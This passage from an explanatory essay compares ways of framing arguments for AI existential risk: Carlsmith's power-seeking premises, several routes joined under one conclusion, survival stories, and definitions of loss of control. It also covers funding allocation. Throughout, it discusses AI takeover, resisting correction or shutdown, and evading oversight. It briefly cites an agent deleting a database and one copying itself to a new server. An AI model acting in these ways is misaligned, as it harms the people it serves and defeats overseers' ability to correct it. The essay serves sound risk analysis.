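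The table shows when each version would cover the seven routes, assuming that the harm is large enough.

| Route | Without "because of problems with their objectives" | Without "unintended" either | "Catastrophic behaviour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes | If the mistake leads to power-seeking | If the mistake leads to power-seeking | Yes |
| Reckless agents | If they seek power | If they seek power | Yes |
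| Misuse | If the AI seeks power against its designers' wishes | If the AI seeks power | Yes |
| Human power grabs | If the AI's designers didn't intend them | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | If AI systems gain power for their owners | In some cases |
| Failures among agents | If agents seek power against their designers' wishes | If agents compete for power | Yes |
| Selection | If it produces such power-seekers | If it produces power-seekers | If it produces catastrophic behaviour |

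Every entry also assumes that the agents are APS systems, because premise 1 hasn't changed. The entries therefore still leave out the insurer's claims software and the bookkeeping agents with their private shorthand. To include them, someone would have to drop the APS definition too, which would remove most of Carlsmith's reasons for thinking these systems would be hard to control.

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung considers making such arguments more general. He thinks this would also make them less concrete and more intricate, so their probabilities would be harder to estimate. For example, estimating the probability of premise 3, which concerns catastrophic behaviour, would require combining the chances that a sensor fails, that a model obeys a tyrant and that training produces a faulty objective. No single experiment would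 provide evidence about all three. A developer told to prevent catastrophic behaviour wouldn't know whether to start with the sensors, the training or the people in charge.

Carlsmith's appendix shows that rough estimates can also hide the effect of a small change. It reduces the argument to three premises, each of which again assumes the earlier ones:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 (65%).
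2. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Deployed, misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

This version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers slightly more cases. Carlsmith lowers premise 2 from 40% to 35% because unsafe systems would look attractive less often if incentives were weak. His figures imply a credence of about 15% in premise 2 if incentives are weak (80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%).

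The three credences multiply to 4.6%, less than the 5.1% from the six premises. But the three premises are true whenever all six are, so their joint probability can't be lower. Carlsmith rounds both results to about 5% and says elsewhere that small differences are noise. That is fair, but it means we can't use his numbers to estimate how much risk a slightly looser premise adds.

### Join several arguments under one conclusion

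Instead of stretching one set of premises over every route, we could give each route its own set. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* takes this approach, listing ten arguments with separate premises and counterarguments. A smaller version with three routes might conclude that at least one of the following will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070:

- *Misaligned power-seeking.* Carlsmith's six premises are true.
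- *AI-enabled coup.* A small group controls superhuman AI that obeys it even against the law, someone in the group uses the AI to seize power, nobody stops them, and the result is lasting and existentially catastrophic.
- *Gradual disempowerment.* AI becomes cheaper than people at nearly all work, companies and governments replace most people with it, institutions stop serving people they no longer need, nobody corrects this in time, nearly all humans permanently lose their influence, and this is an existential catastrophe.

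The conclusion follows if any one of the three arguments succeeds. Showing that safe APS systems are easy to build would defeat only the first. Each argument also has its own evidence. For example, auditors can look for secret loyalties in a model, and an insurer can measure how often its staff override the AI.

The total probability is harder to estimate because the routes may overlap. Suppose the first route has a probability of 5.1%, as in Carlsmith's 2021 estimate, the coup 3%, and gradual disempowerment 2%. The last two figures are invented for the example.

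| How the routes are related | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No future contains more than one | 5.1% + 3% + 2% | 10.1% |
| They are independent | 1 − (0.949 × 0.97 × 0.98) | 9.8% |
| The two smaller ones happen only in futures that also contain the first | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Dung suggests adding up the arguments after conditionalising, so that each new route adds only the catastrophes that the earlier ones haven't covered. For example, suppose that the robots later seize power from the ruler in a third of the coup futures, that half of the gradual disempowerment futures end in a takeover by misaligned AI, and that no future contains both a coup and gradual disempowerment. The coup then adds 2 percentage points and gradual disempowerment adds 1, so the total is 8.1%.

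One route can affect another in several ways:

- It can *cause* the other. A government that has handed most of its work to AI gives misaligned systems more to take over.
- It can *pre-empt* the other, as a lasting world dictatorship might.
- It can *hide* the other. After a year of harmless software errors, investigators may assume that an agent which copied itself to a new server made another error.

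Routes can also share a cause. Suppose all three require the AI progress in premise 1, which Carlsmith put at 65%, and are independent once that progress has happened. The total is then about 9.6%, compared with 9.8% for full independence. With these figures, a shared first premise changes the total much less than a tendency for one kind of catastrophe to turn into another.

Safeguards against one route can also affect the risk from another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment techniques may increase the risk of misuse. Suppose better alignment cuts the risk covered by Carlsmith's argument from 5.1% to 3% but raises the risk of a coup from 3% to 4%. If the routes don't overlap, the total risk falls by 1.1 percentage points. Someone who looked only at Carlsmith's argument would think it had fallen by 2.1 points.

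Separate arguments seem better than looser premises for estimating the total risk. They need more work to avoid double counting, but readers can see where each number comes from and who could reduce that risk. The overlap shouldn't be the main worry, because it can change the total in this example by at most a factor of two, whereas Carlsmith's low and high estimates for his own route were about 1% and about 40%. The list may still leave out a route that nobody has thought of.

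### Reason backwards from survival

We could avoid listing routes to catastrophe by listing the ways to avoid one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with a simple argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. They describe four ways this could happen, which they treat as layers of safety. The argument for catastrophe then needs all four to fail:

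1. *Technical plateau* fails: scientific barriers don't stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
2. *Cultural plateau* fails: humanity doesn't ban the research that would make them so.
3. *Alignment* fails: the systems' goals don't keep them from destroying humanity.
4. *Oversight* fails: people can't reliably detect and disable the systems that have this goal.

Each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% per layer it is 0.01%, and at 10% it is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues see serious difficulties for every layer and think the risk is at least 5%. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%.

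Carlsmith's appendix also restates his premises in positive terms. In the shorter version, he gives a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible, 65% that safe ones won't be much harder to build, and 80% that misaligned systems won't disempower humanity. Together these give about a 95% chance of avoiding the specific kind of catastrophe he describes. Cappelen and colleagues want their layers to cover destruction by AI more generally, and deliberately set aside whether it would come through weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment.

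This removes the problem of adding up routes, but it can also make some of them easy to miss. Alignment and oversight are about systems whose goals would lead them to destroy humanity. A robot army that obeys a dictator may have no such goal, so a test for such goals could find nothing wrong. The definition of survival matters too. Cappelen and colleagues count a loss of autonomy as failing to survive, but they don't count a world in which AI systems hold political control and leave people much freedom in their personal lives. Carlsmith might count that world as permanent disempowerment.

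The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), objects that a technical plateau wouldn't prevent a slow catastrophe. She uses Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks (*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024). For decades before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but they could borrow from one another, so nothing alarmed regulators until the whole system was fragile. Fairly weak AI could make society fragile in a similar way.

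Cappelen and colleagues reply that if such AI drove humanity extinct over hundreds of years, it would have been powerful enough to do so, so there would have been no technical plateau in their sense. This reply makes the argument valid but the first layer much harder to achieve. Someone who gave that layer 50% while thinking of superintelligence should now lower their estimate. Dung makes a similar point about oversight. Even if a category includes a scenario by definition, the estimate will be wrong if nobody considered that scenario when making it.

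The layers can also depend on one another. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) starts with the 50% figures and points out that some oversight methods use AI to watch AI, so they fail if alignment has failed. If half of all oversight is of this kind, its chance of success falls to 25% and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If another part of oversight relies on a ban that has also failed, the risk is 10.4%. The formula already allows for this, since each probability assumes the earlier failures, but people may forget to lower oversight's chance of success.

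Even trying to use one layer can weaken another. In a scenario Grossi describes, an accident leads people to try to ban powerful AI, and research loses its funding. A powerful system appears anyway, mostly through AI improving itself, and the people who have to control it have only outdated methods.

Cappelen and colleagues worry about the opposite case. In their example, safety technology saves a small city from an AI system in 2030, so nobody sees a need for a ban, and a stronger system destroys humanity ten years later. They suggest preparing to use accidents to win support for a ban. Vredenburgh replies that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident would be using its victims as a means to an end. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they don't support causing accidents. Their approach gives clear advice for each layer, such as investing in tools that detect misaligned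 systems, but these examples show that following the advice for one layer can undermine another.

The probabilities are harder to check because Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years. A 0.1% annual risk of destruction would add up to about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000. A test of today's oversight methods provides very little evidence about the longer period.

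The list of layers may also be incomplete. Dung gives the example of many misaligned AI systems that keep one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues agree to add a fifth story for worlds with many powerful systems, though they doubt that missing stories make their estimate much too high. Adding a catch-all layer doesn't solve the problem. Grossi shows that a catch-all with a 50% chance of success halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, but if it contains four separate layers with a 50% chance each, the risk drops to 0.4%.

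Dung concludes that the two methods err in opposite directions. A list of routes to catastrophe may omit some, so it gives a lower bound on the risk, while a list of ways to survive may omit some, so it gives an upper bound. He recommends using both, and treating a lower bound that exceeds the upper bound as a sign that at least one estimate is wrong. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their estimate is, in principle, an upper bound.

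The bounds are only as good as the probabilities behind them, and both must refer to the same outcome over the same period. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the 6.25% from the survival stories therefore don't form a range for the total risk. The 5.1% is an estimate for one kind of catastrophe by 2070, while the 6.25% comes from giving each of four layers an even chance of failing over thousands of years.

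## Whether the argument should stay narrow

Someone who worries about AI agents can defend the precise claim that misaligned systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity, or the general claim that humans will lose control of their future in some way. The general claim is more likely to be true because it covers the precise one and other outcomes too. But it is harder to test, and its meaning depends heavily on how people define "loss of control".

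### What "loss of control" means

Carlsmith uses "loss of control" narrowly. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he describes it as the limiting case of problematic AI power-seeking, which includes resisting correction or shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also focuses on power-seeking that no human intended. It accepts that people could lose control of a system that is merely unpredictable, but does not examine such cases.

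Other definitions are broader. The first three below come from a comparison by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*:

- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- The International AI Safety Report refers to AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". It distinguishes *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from *passive* loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or trust.
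- A 2025 bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. On a literal reading, this covers the agent that removed someone from a gym's waiting list.
- *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting goals and achieving them. By this definition, people could lose some control to AI long before it reached superintelligence, and the possibility has existed for a long time.

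*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds *control inversion*, in which an AI system comes to control the people who were supposed to control it.

The table applies four of these definitions to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Carlsmith | EU code | International AI Safety Report | *Reframing AI Loss of Control* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems take over the world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
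| A coding agent deletes Lemkin's database | No | Arguably | No, because he easily regained control | Yes |
| The energy ministry can no longer run its grid | No | Perhaps, if it can't safely shut the agent down | Yes, if there is no clear way back | Yes |
| A dictator rules through obedient AI | No | No | No, because the dictator is in control | Yes, for everyone else |

Even the two official definitions leave out the dictator, so a regulator could cover every "loss of control" risk and still miss AI-enabled coups.

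The definitions also differ in how bad the outcome has to be. Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate an economic cost, and the estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They suggest using *deviation* for events that cost less than about $1.4 billion, *bounded* loss of control for disasters that people can contain, perhaps at great cost, and *strict* loss of control for permanent harm on the largest scale, such as extinction.

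If harms as small as a deleted database count, AI agents have already escaped human control, and showing this doesn't require a six-premise argument. Including more causes doesn't create this problem, because other outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship, could be as bad as an AI takeover. A general argument about existential risk should therefore include more causes but still count only harms that severe.

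### What a narrow claim makes possible

Thorstad could challenge a specific step in Carlsmith's argument, from a faulty objective to the pursuit of power, because the premises depend on it. Someone who claims only that humans will somehow lose control could answer Thorstad by switching to the risk of coups, then answer an objection about coups by switching to delegation, so it would be hard to say what evidence could prove this person wrong.

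The routes also need different defences, because an agent that looks for ways around its overseers is not the same problem as a faulty sensor or a badly drafted law. Stix and colleagues add that, without a clear definition, people may "cry wolf" over minor events and make others sceptical of the serious ones.

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) shows how much a narrow question can reveal. Bales assumes that AI systems gain a great deal of power and asks whether humans would lose theirs. He mentions two other ways that humans could lose power. A group of people might use AI to seize it, or AI might make the world so complex that humans could no longer understand or shape what happens. He thinks both deserve attention, but sets them aside to study AI takeover.

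AI systems could gain power in Carlsmith's sense without disempowering humans. Bales calls this kind of power *power-to*, the ability to achieve things, and one party can gain it without another losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while her patients become healthier. *Power-over*, by contrast, is the ability to make others do things they otherwise wouldn't. If an AI system gains illegitimate power over people, Bales counts them as disempowered by definition, whether or not they are worse off. A defender of the power-seeking argument therefore has to show that AI systems would take power over humans, or would gain or use power-to in ways that disempower them.

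Bales thinks AI systems would have the most reason to control people if they were strong enough to do so but still needed human labour or feared human resistance. The argument is also simplest if force works better than trade. A system that attacked people would risk retaliation, including from AI systems still under human control, so it might prefer to trade for what it wanted. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, which he considers speculative.

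His analysis suggests another reason to keep the routes apart, because the same fact can count against one and in favour of another. If AI had no use for human labour, it would have less reason to dominate people, but gradual disempowerment would become more likely because companies and governments would no longer need people. Anyone who treated the fact simply as evidence for "loss of control" would miss these opposite effects.

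A defender of the general case can reply that each route to harm can have its own evidence and premises, as in the version that joins several arguments under one conclusion. Refuting one route would then lower the total estimate of risk. This answers the charge of vagueness well, but it turns the general case back into several narrow arguments.

### What a single route leaves out

The main practical objection to a narrow argument is that people may take its estimate, such as Carlsmith's 5%, for the total risk.

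*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists several estimates under the question of how likely a catastrophe from power-seeking AI is. Carlsmith's reviewers put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at anywhere from 0.00002% to more than 77%. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 0.3% at first and 1% after discussion.

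But the same list includes a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. It also includes a 2022 tournament in which AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%. Neither question was limited to power-seeking, and the question about extinction leaves out futures in which humans survive without power. The survey's 5% and Carlsmith's 5% therefore measure different things. Clear labels would help with both mistakes, but a broader argument would help with only the first.

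Focusing on one route can also lead to safeguards that make another worse. A regulator worried about misaligned AI might give officials close oversight of AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that such oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials.

Solving alignment might not be enough either. Stix and colleagues expect that *pure malfunctions*, their term for failures that don't come from misalignment, might still occur. Gradual disempowerment also doesn't depend on misalignment.

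Carlsmith has since described a similar problem. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, a talk from July 2025, he expects AI to outcompete humans at almost all work eventually. But he distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When someone hires a guard for her children, the guard does the work, but her values direct it. Human values could likewise still direct work done by AI.

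Agents with good values might still lose to rivals without them. Technical alignment research tries to reduce the extra effort needed to give AI good goals, which Carlsmith calls an *alignment tax*. Even if no extra effort were needed, good values could themselves be a disadvantage, because an agent that refuses to lie, or has to protect fragile human bodies, can't copy every strategy its rivals use.

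Carlsmith's extreme example is a "locust-like" value system whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Ordinary rivals in an arms race can agree to stop, because both would rather spend the money on something else. Agents with locust-like values have no reason to agree, because they want growth itself. Carlsmith thinks this kind of competition is the clearest way to frame the worry behind gradual disempowerment.

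A defender of the narrow focus can answer that aligned AI would help people with all these problems. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says his central concern is getting safe, superintelligent help. He accepts that solving alignment in his sense may not be enough, especially under continuing competition, but thinks it is still worth doing. This is a good reason to work hard on alignment, but it is less reassuring about coups, because a dictator with aligned AI would get the same help.

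### Who has taken which position

Since 2023, some work has kept the argument narrow and some has broadened it. Bales and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* study power-seeking alone. Kulveit and colleagues developed the idea of gradual disempowerment as a deliberate contrast to sudden takeovers, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* has the broadest definition of loss of control. Stix and colleagues take a middle position, including failures that don't involve misalignment but leaving out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, even though it is the outcome in Carlsmith's fifth premise.

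Carlsmith has discussed other dangers without giving up his narrow definition. Critch, who disagreed with him about which problem should come first, has long wanted the wider problems to get more attention.

80,000 Hours covers different AI risks in separate profiles. Its power-seeking profile, updated in July 2025, makes a case much like Carlsmith's and refers readers elsewhere for other major AI risks. A second profile covers extreme power concentration. A third, on gradual disempowerment, summarises the six claims of Kulveit and colleagues and notes disagreement about how the problem relates to alignment. The website lists power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration among its core problems, and gradual disempowerment and catastrophic AI misuse among its emerging priorities.

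Separate accounts can still overlap. Hadshar's power concentration profile covers power grabs, but it also describes governments that stop serving citizens once AI companies pay most of the taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the same mechanism, so we can't simply add the probabilities for the two accounts.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose a funder can pay for 100 more researchers and has to divide them between research on alignment and research on limiting concentrated power. Carlsmith estimates a risk of about 5% from misaligned power-seeking but gives no figure for coups. If the funder treats the missing figure as zero, it will assign all 100 researchers to alignment.

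Now suppose the funder puts the existential risk from concentrated power at 1%, a figure invented for this example. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them on power-seeking. It knows of only a few dozen who work on AI-enabled power concentration. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants for that work, a $4 million programme.

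Take 2,000 people for alignment and 40 for concentrated power, and assume that doubling the number of people removes the same share of the risk in either field. The value of one more researcher is then roughly proportional to the risk divided by the number already working on it:

- Alignment: 5% ÷ 2,000 = 0.0025%
- Concentrated power: 1% ÷ 40 = 0.025%

An extra researcher on concentrated power is worth ten times as much, even though the risk is only a fifth as large. This advantage would last until about 400 people worked on concentrated power, so all 100 new researchers should work on it.

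The result depends on rough assumptions. The two fields would rank equally if the risk from concentrated power were 0.1%, or if work on it were a tenth as effective. 80,000 Hours can't yet tell how effective this work is, and warns that some of it could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or starting a scramble for power. If 55% of projects did good and each of the other 45% did an equal amount of harm, the average project would be a tenth as useful as a successful one. For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

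A single broad estimate, such as a 6% chance of humans losing control, also wouldn't help the funder decide which researchers to hire. The funder needs a separate estimate for each route, and those estimates are easier to make and criticise if each argument stays narrow. Carlsmith's premises should therefore stay as they are, but nobody should divide a budget using them alone.

Some measures are worth funding whether or not the argument stays narrow. Audits of a model's objectives, for example, make it harder for a person or an AI system to tamper with those objectives unnoticed. The table shows the measures that would probably follow from each framing.

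| Measure | If only misaligned power-seeking counts | If concentrated power counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden objectives | Fund | Fund |
| Security against tampering inside AI companies | Fund | Fund |
| Training models to follow their developers more reliably | Fund | Fund, with limits on what developers can order |
| Contracts that limit any one actor's influence over AI | Little reason to fund | Fund |
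| Data centres in more democracies | Perhaps oppose, if they intensify competition | Fund |
| One AI project instead of several rivals | Support, if it reduces pressure to neglect safety | Oppose, unless outsiders can check its leaders |

A funder has to choose between the framings when deciding whether to back a single AI project, but not when paying only for audits and security.
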